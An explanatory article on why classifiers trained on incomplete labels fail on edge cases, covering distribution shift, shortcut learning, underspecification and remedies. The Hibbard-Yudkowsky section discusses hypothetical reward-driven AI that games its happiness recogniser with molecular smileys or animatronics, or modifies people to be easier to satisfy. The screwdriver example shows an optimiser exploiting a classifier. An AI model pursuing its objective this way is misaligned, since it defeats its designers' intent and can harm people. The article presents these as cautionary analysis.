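# Edge cases and the reliability of classifiers trained on incomplete labelled data

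## What a classifier learns from labels, and what an edge case is

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of classes. One classifier might sort emails into "spam" and "not spam", and another might sort chest X-rays into "collapsed lung" and "no collapsed lung". A supervised classifier learns to do this from examples to which a person or some other source has already assigned a class, called a label. People use such classifiers to sort wildlife photographs and read medical scans, and usually judge them by the share of inputs they classify correctly.

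An edge case is an input of a kind that appears rarely or not at all in the labelled examples. Classifiers with excellent average scores often do badly on edge cases, which are too few to affect the average much. Collecting more labels helps up to a point. Researchers have also tried having people and the learner look for the missing labels together, and giving the learner its own goals or an explanation of what the labels are for. We need to know what ordinary training does with the labels it has to judge any of these approaches.

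### How training works

A classifier might learn to tell cows from camels in photographs. Each photograph is an input, x, stored as a long list of pixel values, and its label, y, is "cow" or "camel". A hypothesis is a candidate rule, f, that assigns a class to any photograph. The learning algorithm selects from a huge number of hypotheses. In a neural network, each setting of the weights is a different hypothesis.

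Choosing requires a score for mistakes. The loss, ℓ(f(x), y), measures how bad the output f(x) is when the label is y. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. Neural networks mostly train on a smoother version, in which the network gives each class a probability and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right class. A cow photograph to which the network gives 99% for "cow" costs about 0.01. At 50% it costs 0.69, and at 1% it costs 4.6. Training adjusts the weights step by step to bring down the average over the n labelled examples:

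training error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The user, though, wants a low loss on photographs that nobody has labelled yet. The expected loss over the inputs the classifier will receive is called the risk, written R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). The default nearly everywhere is to pick the hypothesis with the lowest training error and hope that its risk is low too. This is called empirical risk minimisation.

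The hope rests on the assumption that the training examples and all later inputs are independent draws from one probability distribution. "One distribution" means that if a calf appears in one training photograph in a hundred, it will appear in about one in a hundred later photographs. "Independent" means that one draw has no bearing on the next, a condition that is easier to violate than it sounds. An automatic wildlife camera fires several frames about a second apart, so five frames of the same coyote are closer to one independent example than to five.

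Under that assumption, a developer can easily estimate the risk by setting aside some labelled examples at random, training on the rest, and measuring the error on the ones set aside, called the test set. The estimate is fair for inputs that arrive in the same way as the training data, but it doesn't measure the risk for any others, because the random split makes the training and test sets alike. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that data are not shuffled this way in nature.

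The distribution has changed when inputs occur with different probabilities in use than in the training data. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much such a change can raise a classifier's error rate, using images from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Their classifier got 19.06% of images wrong at the camera locations used in training and 41.04% wrong at new locations in the same region. The overall mix of species was similar in both, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than twice as high.

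Newer models also lose accuracy on images from new places. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) adapted a large model, pre-trained on images and text, to African camera images. Its accuracy was 84.77% on African images and 16.17% on American ones. Some of that drop may come from differences in species between the continents rather than differences in scenery. A classifier can also cause the distribution to change. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, mention spammers, who rewrite their messages in response to the filter.

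### The cow-and-camel classifier

Suppose now that nearly all the cows in the cow and camel photographs stand on grass, with a handful elsewhere, and every camel stands on sand. The developer trains a network on these photographs, and it gets an excellent score on a test set with the same flaw. Someone then submits a photograph of a cow on a beach.

Arjovsky and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a network trained to tell cows from camels labels green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The network is using the background as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) recreates this example with artificial numerical data, in which each animal appears against its usual background with a probability between 0.95 and 0.99. At 0.99, a rule that ignores the animal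 is right 99 times in 100. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) states that relying on the background "barely hurts the loss".

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) credits Beery and colleagues with training a network to tell camels from cows, but they instead ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image-labelling service. The service gave "cow" a score of 0.99 for a cow in an Alpine pasture, listed only things like water and beach for a cow by the sea, and gave nothing more specific than "mammal" for the third. This is evidence that an unusual setting can keep a classifier from recognising a cow, but there are only three pictures. The measured evidence comes from the camera traps.

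### Four gaps in the labels

Cows on beaches are rare in this training data, but present. They form a subpopulation, a group of inputs similar enough that learning the label of one helps with the others. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a hip-fracture classifier that caught 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures (13% of the total) and 90.0% of visually subtle ones (6%). In a second collection, of limb X-rays, images showing metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal class, yet the classifier did better than average on them, presumably because metal is easy to see on an X-ray. How much it hurts to have few examples of a subpopulation therefore depends on how hard those examples are to classify.

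A camel on grass is an absent case, because the data contain camels and grass but never together. Taylor and colleagues retell an old parable about a US Army network that seemed to learn to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, until its builders noticed that every Soviet tank had been photographed in sunshine and every American tank under cloud. The story isn't reliable as history, but it shows how an absent case differs from a rare one. A developer can give extra weight to a few images of cows on beaches, but can't do the same for Soviet tanks under cloud because the data contain none.

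A classifier trained only on cows and camels has no correct answer for a llama, because "llama" is not one of its classes. In *General Supervised Learning Framework for Open World Classification*, Bhavaraju, Basiri and Nicholson (2026) call a problem closed-world when the training data cover every class that will occur, and open-world when they may not. They point out that a developer may not know in advance which kind of problem it is. Their classifier spreads a total probability of 1 over the classes it knows, so it labels the llama as some mixture of cow and camel. They hypothesise that this mixture is detectably different from those that real cows and camels produce. More photographs of cows and camels would not supply the missing class, so someone has to change the list of classes.

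Finally, competent people can disagree about how to label an object they both see clearly. One might label a fibreglass cow outside a steakhouse "cow", and another "not cow". The right label depends on the purpose: it is "not cow" for counting livestock, but probably "cow" for finding pictures for a menu. A third labeller would only add another opinion, because the problem is not simply a missing label, and a majority vote would produce a single label that hides the disagreement.

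Measurements of this last gap are harder to find, but the limb X-rays give some indication of it. They were originally labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", and a radiologist later reviewed them in more detail. The original label was "abnormal" for 92% of the images in which the radiologist saw a fracture, but for only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists in daily practice pass over findings that do not matter for the patient. If so, many of the other 40% were labelled normal because the original labellers had a different view of what "abnormal" was for. But only one radiologist did the review, and it cannot distinguish a difference of view from a mistake.

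All of these inputs can turn up in ordinary use without anyone intending harm, whereas an adversarial example is an input that someone builds to fool a classifier, often by slightly changing an ordinary one.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose that 99.9% of inputs are ordinary and the classifier gets 0.1% of them wrong. The other 0.1% are edge cases, and it gets half of those wrong. Over a million inputs:

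| Inputs | Number | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,000 | 0.1% | 999 |
| Edge cases | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 0.15% | 1,499 |

The classifier's accuracy is about 99.85%, although it does no better than chance on edge cases with two classes. Edge cases make up a thousandth of the inputs but account for a third of the errors. Accuracy would rise only to 99.90% if the classifier got every edge case right, and fall only to 99.80% if it got every one wrong.

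Average accuracy weights each group's accuracy by the group's size. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that this reveals little about differences between groups. The weights also reflect only one distribution of inputs. If edge cases grew from 0.1% of inputs to 10%, the same classifier's average accuracy would drop to 94.9%, even though its error rate on each group stayed the same.

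Real benchmarks show the pattern at less extreme proportions. Waterbirds is a set of bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that ordinary training on Waterbirds gave an average accuracy of 98.08% and an accuracy of 70.65% on the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the figures were 95.33% and 44.89%.

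Those benchmarks come with the groups marked, but most data do not, so nobody can calculate the second number for them. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) describes subclasses as often unlabelled or even unidentified, and gives the example of a classifier that does well overall while consistently labelling a rare but critical type of lesion "benign". Hospitals do record some details about their scans, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) cautions that the failures that matter to patients do not always match the details available to developers.

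### When a few errors matter

Errors on edge cases often matter little. If a photo album mislabels 500 unusual pictures in a million, its owner will live with it. The same 500 errors matter much more when each does serious harm. Suppose an ordinary error does 1 unit of damage and an error on an edge case does 1,000. The ordinary errors in the table then do 999 units of damage and the edge-case errors do 500,000, so more than 99% of the damage comes from cases that barely affect the accuracy figure.

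Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They measured its AUC, which is the chance that it gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, but in 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set, the patient already had a chest drain, the usual treatment. The AUC was 0.94 on those images and 0.77 on images of patients without a drain. The classifier was therefore weakest on the patients who most needed it, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually harmless.

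Errors can also be concentrated in one group of people. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers software that British police use to search custody photographs for a face. The software matches faces rather than sorting them into fixed classes, but like a classifier, it decides yes or no by comparing a score with a threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, at the setting police used, the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches for people who were in the database. When the laboratory searched for people who were not in the database, using a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches in this test, but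 the software then found only 91.9% of true matches.

The laboratory tested a finished product, so we cannot tell from its figures whether a shortage of training examples caused the difference. We can see from them how uneven errors can be even when the headline figure is good. The Home Office says that trained staff check every match. However, Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that inspectors found investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it.

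The rarity of edge cases offers even less protection when a system searches for inputs that the classifier scores highly. Taylor and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and a second system told to make whatever the classifier scores as a screwdriver. The easiest solution may be an extremely tiny screwdriver. The 10,000 other objects included nothing like it, because nobody collecting them had reason to think of it. Suppose the second system can choose among a million designs, and only one useless design scores higher than every good one. The system will always choose that design because it picks the highest score, whereas a person choosing at random would almost never pick it.

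## Why the labels leave edge cases undecided and how training decides them

The training photographs of cows and camels include no camel on grass, so none of their labels covers that case. The classifier will still assign it a class. Many hypotheses fit any given set of labels, and the class depends on which one training produced.

### How many rules fit the same labels

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which the inputs are the sixteen strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, and the true label of each string is its first digit. A hypothesis assigns 0 or 1 to each string, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, hypotheses. Suppose the learner sees only the labels of the eight strings that begin with 0. The hypotheses that fit those labels can assign either label to each of the other eight strings, so 2⁸, or 256, hypotheses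 remain. Of these, 128 assign 1 to the string 1010 and 128 assign 0, and the split is the same for every other unlabelled string.

The numbers for pictures are far larger. In *Magical Categories*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the example of black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept, in his sense, is any way of dividing these images into positive and negative ones, so there are 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible concepts. Each label halves the number of concepts that still fit. A learner using only the labels would therefore need one for every possible image to narrow the concepts to one, which would leave no images to predict.

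The no-free-lunch theorem derives error rates from this count. If every hypothesis is equally likely to be true, the labels on some inputs carry no information about the labels on the rest. Every learning algorithm then misclassifies half of the unseen inputs on average when there are two classes, and (k − 1)/k of them when there are k. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this assumption is strange, because someone who had seen a blue sky every day for a thousand years would have to consider a green one just as likely tomorrow.

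### The dispute about smiling faces

Yudkowsky was arguing against a proposal by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard suggested training relatively simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful machines, as the source of their rewards. Hibbard preferred this to written laws because laws are ambiguous and need interpretation. Yudkowsky objected that a machine rewarded this way might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

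In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the objection contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He wrote that even simple networks could learn that difference. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he added that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than people.

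Yudkowsky answered that a program can trivially tell two images apart by comparing their pixels, but classifying them also requires knowing which differences matter. In his example, a machine learns from three smiles labelled positive, and from frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. It is then shown a fourth smile and a molecular smiley. The training labels fit a concept that counts both new images as smiles, and they equally fit one that counts only the fourth smile. A person who immediately rejects the molecular smiley is relying on what they want the machine to do. Someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint.

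Hibbard is right that a network could learn to reject molecular smileys, but someone would first have to think of including some in the training data. "More accurate than people" has to mean more accurate on some collection of images, and a recogniser can score perfectly on a collection without molecular smileys and still accept them. Yudkowsky's count shows only that the labels don't rule out a recogniser that accepts them, not that a real one would.

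He gives a harder case, in which more labels of the same kind could not help. A patient on life support who still breathes but has lost much of her brain raises moral questions that nobody in ancient Greece had to face. Suppose a classifier learned from labelled pictures of living and dead people of that time. The moral considerations that matter for the patient did not influence those labels, so the classifier could not learn them from the labels.

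Hibbard had already revised his design in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning what happiness looks like, and people's agreement would reinforce what it learned. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then mass-produce things resembling a programmer who says "Yes, that's happiness!" *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) concedes a different error, which is that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard still rejects the smiley-face claim and calls it moot.

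In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) argues that Hibbard's machine would build cheap animatronic figures that mimic happiness, and he adds in a footnote that Hibbard has acknowledged this flaw. The 2012 note does not quite support that. But Soares clearly explains why the labels would fail. He considers the number of human-shaped things that look happy, their size, and their moral worth. Almost all such things in human experience have been people about two metres tall who matter morally. Examples from ordinary life therefore hardly vary in size or moral worth, so a learner cannot find out from them that either one matters.

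### Why learning works anyway

The no-free-lunch argument assumes that every hypothesis is equally likely. Plenty of classifiers work because this assumption does not hold in practice. Real learning algorithms have an inductive bias, meaning that they favour some hypotheses over others that fit the labels equally well. The argument rules out only learning without such a bias. Yudkowsky agrees, and describes supervised learning as "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias".

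Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that a preference for simple patterns suits a very wide range of real problems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A million 1s have a very short program, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly don't. Most possible data sets are like the coin tosses, since at most about one string in 500,000 has a program even 20 binary digits shorter than itself. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several collections of images and tables, the result on most of them was far smaller than random labels would allow. Networks also do well outside the field they were designed for. For example, convolutional networks, which were designed for images, learned from tables of figures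 on subjects such as airline delays once the researchers had rearranged the figures into pictures.

A standard bound shows how simplicity helps. With probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

K is the length in bits of the hypothesis's shortest description, and n is the number of training examples. If a hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe and there are 100,000 examples, then with 95% confidence its risk is at most about 6 percentage points above its training error.

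The bound does little to protect edge cases, because it limits only the average error over the training distribution. Goldblum and colleagues study problems that a learner cannot learn, and they distinguish these from failures on inputs outside the training distribution.

The binary strings show that a sensible bias can still go wrong, depending on which strings are labelled. When only the eight strings beginning with 0 have labels, the simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong about all eight of the others. When Lattimore and Hutter instead choose the labelled strings by tossing a coin, a learner with the same bias very likely finds that the simplest rule that fits is "copy the first digit", which makes no errors. With so few strings, which rule is simplest depends on the programming language, but they say this dependence disappears in larger examples.

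### A thousand photographs of cows and camels

Suppose a photograph has just two features, the animal and the background, and a network can detect both. The training data are 500 cows on grass and 500 camels on sand. The labels determine the correct output for those two combinations but not for cows on sand or camels on grass, so four rules fit the data. In a second version of the data, 10 of the 500 cows stand on sand instead of grass.

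| Rule | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Errors, first version | Errors, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the animal | cow | camel | 0 | 0 |
| Go by the background | camel | cow | 0 | 10 |
| "Cow" if there is a cow or grass | cow | cow | 0 | 0 |
| "Cow" only if there is a cow on grass | camel | camel | 0 | 10 |

The first version is a case of underspecification, in which several hypotheses fit the labels equally well but disagree elsewhere. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) define the "underspecification gap" as the difference between the information in the data and the information needed to do the task as desired. Here the missing information is that the labels refer to the animal. A developer cannot supply such information once for all tasks, for example by building networks that always prefer shape to colour, because colour may be the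 better guide for traffic signs, as Teney and colleagues note.

In the second version, the background rule is still right 99% of the time. Two of the rules now make errors on the ten cows on sand, but the third still makes no errors, and it would call every camel on grass a cow. Labels for a rare case don't necessarily determine how a classifier will treat a case missing from the data, even when the two cases look like mirror images.

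Real photographs also differ in many small details, so a network has another way to reach zero training errors. It can classify by background and memorise the ten exceptions individually, but it will then mislabel new photographs of cows on beaches as camels.

### How training ends up with one rule

Getting the exceptions right can reduce the loss only slightly. A network that gives every photograph a 50% chance of being a cow has an average loss of 0.69. If it learns to go by the background with 99% confidence, then in the second version of the data 990 photographs have a loss of about 0.01 each and the ten exceptions have a loss of 4.6 each. The average is then 0.056, so using the background alone removes more than nine-tenths of the loss.

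Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In a very simple network, with one weight for the animal and one for the background, each photograph pushes on a weight in proportion to the strength of the feature multiplied by 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class. At the start, that probability is 0.5 for every photograph, so 1 minus it is also 0.5. If both features have strength 1, all 1,000 photographs push the animal weight the right way, for a total of 500. For the background weight, 990 photographs push one way and ten push the other, for a net 490, so the two weights would grow almost equally fast.

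However, backgrounds are often easier to detect than animals. To reflect this, *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* makes the background signal 100 times as strong as the animal signal in its artificial cow and camel data. The push on the animal weight is then 5 instead of 500, and the background weight initially grows 98 times as fast as the animal weight.

Eventually the network assigns a probability of about 99% to the correct class on the ordinary photographs and 1% on the exceptions. The 990 ordinary photographs then push the background weight up with a total of 990 × 0.01 = 9.9, and the ten exceptions push it down with the same total (10 × 0.99), so the weight stops changing. All the photographs still push the animal weight in the right direction, but with a total of only about 0.2. The network could still learn to classify by the animal, but it would take a great many more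 training steps.

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves a similar result for a two-layer network. When the majority group is large enough, each early step of training makes the majority's background contribute more to the output. If the background is also a less noisy signal than the animal, it almost entirely determines the output for most of the class.

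Researchers disagree about how far a preference for simple features explains such failures. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes two earlier explanations. In one, the animal's shape predicts the label imperfectly, so the background adds useful information. In the other, which the paper attributes to Shah and colleagues (2020) among others, both features predict the label perfectly, but the background is simpler to learn, so gradient descent favours it.

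Neither explanation covers the case that Nagarajan and colleagues tested. They divided the handwritten digits of MNIST into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and converted the images into a form in which a linear rule could separate the classes perfectly. They then added a number to each image to represent a background colour, which matched the class more often than not. The classifier did not need this number, but its accuracy fell when the researchers reversed the match at test time. The drop was larger when the number had matched the class more closely in training.

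They trace the failure to two causes, which they call geometric and statistical skew. Geometric skew arises, roughly, because fitting a few exceptions takes less adjustment than fitting a whole class, so a classifier can rely on the background and adjust for the exceptions. Statistical skew is the slow correction in the calculation above. They also prove that without either skew, classifiers of this kind do not rely on the background in such easy tasks. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but experiments with larger networks showed the effects of both skews.

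Modern networks usually have enough weights to fit every training label, including the exceptions. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) propose that such networks tend towards solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. A network that classifies by background has to memorise ten cows, while one that classifies by the animal might have to memorise every photograph in which the animal is hidden or blurred, perhaps fifty in all.

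Simulations by Sagawa and colleagues support this account. They generated 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, and made the background a much clearer signal than the class itself. A fairly small model had the lowest error on the worst group, 28.5%, while the largest models levelled off at about 55%. When the researchers replaced the background signal with noise, or made the groups equal in size, large models no longer did worse than small ones. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identifies a set of critical neurons that strongly affect accuracy on minority examples during training but hardly affect accuracy on the majority. Because the network relies largely on these separate neurons to get its minority training examples right, there is little reason to expect it to do as well on new minority examples.

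### Same data, different random seeds

Chance also affects which rule a classifier learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, begin with a basic model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of cases grows at the rate β − 1/D, and only that rate can be determined from the early data. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.25 and D = 20 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Yet about 48% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and less than 5% at the peak of the second. A program that fits the early cases will return one pair or the other depending on the values it starts from.

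D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They trained the ResNet-50 network fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, and fine-tuned it thirty times, which means they trained it further on the labels for a particular task. They tested every network on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on distorted copies of them, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

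| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The runs scored almost the same on ordinary pictures. Their scores differed ten or twenty times as much on some of the distorted pictures, and a run's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on these. A developer who keeps the run with the best test score therefore leaves its performance on pixelated pictures more or less to chance.

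The drop in average accuracy is much larger than the differences between runs. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, with a standard deviation of only 2.4 points between runs. Most of the drop was common to every seed, so it must come from the data and from biases that all the runs share.

Classifiers with similar average accuracy can disagree about individual pictures. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different answers for 24.5% of the ImageNet pictures whose classes also occur in ObjectNet, and for 50.9% of the ObjectNet pictures. BiT runs disagreed on 9.4% and 25.3%, respectively. Some increase from ImageNet to ObjectNet is unavoidable, since classifiers that make more mistakes have more ways to differ. D'Amour and colleagues found that chance alone very probably could not explain the spread in ObjectNet accuracy.

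The effect also appeared in a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Ten versions, which differed only in their random starting point for fine-tuning, varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. This evidence is weaker because only 287 images came from the new camera. Two of the versions had almost the same confidence on images from all four familiar cameras but clearly different confidence on images from the fifth.

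Most classifiers now start from a pre-trained network, and pre-training can also influence which rule the classifier learns. Fine-tuning changes the network to reduce its errors on the new labels, so if two rules do equally well on those labels, the network tends to learn whichever one it was already closer to. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained the language network BERT five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 fine-tuned networks did about equally well on the standard test.

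They then measured whether each network rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Networks from the same pre-training run were more similar to one another than chance would explain. The fine-tuning labels did not settle how much the network should rely on gender, so what remained from pre-training partly determined it.

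D'Amour and colleagues link these results to work on shortcut learning by Geirhos and colleagues (2020), who also point out that many rules can pass an ordinary test while only some match the intended solution. All of these networks are small by the standards of 2026. Santamaria and colleagues found with wildlife cameras that large pre-trained models can still fail badly in a new place, but their result doesn't show how much of the failure would change with the seed.

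### Getting more out of the same labels

Several remedies keep the existing labels and change how training uses them. The simplest gives rare groups more weight. If a group makes up a fraction p of the training data, each of its examples counts 1/p times. In the second version of the cow and camel data, each cow on sand counts 100 times and every other photograph about twice. The three groups then have equal total weight, and the background rule, which gets one whole group wrong, falls from 99% accuracy to a weighted accuracy of 67%.

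Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, goes further and minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst. The background rule is wrong 100% of the time on its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues say that group DRO usually works better than reweighting, but the two methods are closely related. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under certain technical conditions, minimising the worst error across several sources of data amounts to minimising a weighted average of their errors.

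Both methods can fail in large networks. Once a network has memorised the ten cows on sand, their loss is so close to zero that it stays small even when multiplied by 100. Sagawa and colleagues measured this with reweighting on Waterbirds and CelebA. The rarest group was waterbirds over land in Waterbirds and blond men in CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair.

| Model, trained with reweighting | Worst-group error, Waterbirds | Worst-group error, CelebA |
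|---|---|---|
| Best small model | 26.6% | 25.6% |
| Large models with no training errors | 42.4% or more | over 60% |

The large models did better on average but worse on the worst group. Stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit individual examples, improved the worst group but lowered the average somewhat. Discarding data also helped. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data, with the majority groups cut to the size of the smallest, did about as well as a small model trained on all of it. For the cows and camels, this would mean keeping ten photographs from each group and discarding 970.

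All of this requires someone to mark which group each training photograph belongs to, though not the photographs that arrive later, so someone must already suspect that the background matters. Extra weight also cannot help a group with no training photographs, such as camels on grass.

Invariant risk minimisation, a method proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, requires less information, only the source of each photograph. For example, 80% of cows might stand on grass in photographs from one country and 90% in those from another. The method looks for features on which the same final rule works best in both countries. Because the link between grass and cows varies, the background should drop out without anyone having to name it in advance. But if the link is equally strong everywhere, comparing countries cannot expose it. Results in practice have been modest. Nagarajan and colleagues cite a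 large survey from 2020 which suggested that ordinary training may do just as well as the methods designed to replace it.

Another approach is to keep a trained network and retrain only its last layer, the part that combines the features into a class, on a small set in which every group is equally common. Someone has to find images of cows on sand and camels on grass for this set. Retraining the last layer can work only if the network has already learned to detect the animal but gives it too little weight. Teney and colleagues trained several networks that each had to rely on different features, and found features that ordinary training had ignored.

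Training only the upper part of a network does not prevent memorising either. For all the Waterbirds models in the table, the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of a fixed pre-trained network. When they made that classifier wide enough, its accuracy on the worst group still fell.

Augmentation makes altered copies of the training photographs that keep their original labels. A developer could cut out the camels and paste them onto grass, which would fill the empty group without new labels. The developer has to know to change the background, and that doing so doesn't change the correct label. The same alteration can do harm on another task. For example, random colour changes might help an animal classifier but ruin a traffic sign classifier.

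Broad pre-training requires the least of the developer, who need not identify the missing group. It works if the pre-training data happen to include something similar enough to that group. BiT scored 52.0% on ObjectNet, compared with 25.9% for ResNet-50, but BiT was also a larger network, so the extra data may not explain the whole difference. BiT still scored 34 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and its runs still disagreed on a quarter of the pictures. A developer who relies on pre-training also has no simple way to tell which edge cases it has covered. For camels on grass, the only direct check is to collect and label some photographs of them and test the classifier on those.

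## How much labelled data it takes to cover rare cases

A developer who needs photographs of camels on grass could collect photographs at random until some turn up. How long that takes depends mostly on how rare such photographs are. Learning theory gives the number of examples a learner needs for a low average error, but that number can be far too small to cover rare cases.

### What a learning bound guarantees

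Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set of hypotheses, H, and write |H| for how many there are. On n random examples, the training error of any one hypothesis is usually close to its risk. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it is too low by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But the learner picks a hypothesis because its training error is low, so it may pick one that was merely lucky. The chance that at least one of the hypotheses was that lucky is at most |H| × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for every hypothesis at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

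risk ≤ training error + √[(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

This is the simplicity bound from the previous section when every hypothesis has a description of the same length. With a million hypotheses and 95% confidence, about 84,000 examples keep the risk within one percentage point of the training error. A trillion hypotheses would need only about 153,000, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

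The guarantee limits the risk, which is an average over all inputs. A subpopulation that makes up a fraction p of inputs adds p times its error rate to the risk, so a risk of at most ε limits the error rate on that subpopulation to ε/p. If ε is 1% and p is 0.1%, the limit is 1,000%, so the classifier could get the whole subpopulation wrong. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% on it, the developer would need a risk of at most 0.01%. With a million hypotheses, this takes about 168,000 examples if the chosen hypothesis fits every one of them, because a hypothesis with a higher risk would very probably have made an error by then. Under the general bound, which allows for training errors, it takes about 840 million examples to narrow the gap between the training error rate and the risk to 0.01 percentage points. A subpopulation that never occurs in the training distribution has p = 0, so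 no number of examples gives a guarantee for it.

Neural networks have too many possible settings for |H| to be useful. Theorists therefore use other measures, such as Rademacher complexity, which is how well the hypotheses can fit labels chosen by coin toss. It is 1 if they can fit any labels. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which modern networks fitted randomly labelled data perfectly. The complexity of such a network is close to 1, and a bound that adds 1 to the training error allows any error rate.

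### When the inputs come from a different distribution

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound for classifiers that train on one distribution and work on another, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). For every hypothesis in H,

risk in the new place ≤ risk in the training distribution + D + λ

D measures how much the two distributions differ in ways that matter to the hypotheses in H. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of hypotheses, between how often the pair disagrees on training inputs and how often it disagrees on new ones. λ is the lowest sum of risks on the two distributions that any single hypothesis in H can achieve.

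For example, take the four rules for cows and camels from the previous section. In the training distribution, 1% of the photographs show cows on sand and none show camels on grass. Suppose all four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the new place. The animal rule and the background rule disagree on 1% of training photographs and 50% of new ones, so D is 0.49. The animal rule is always right in both places, so λ is 0.

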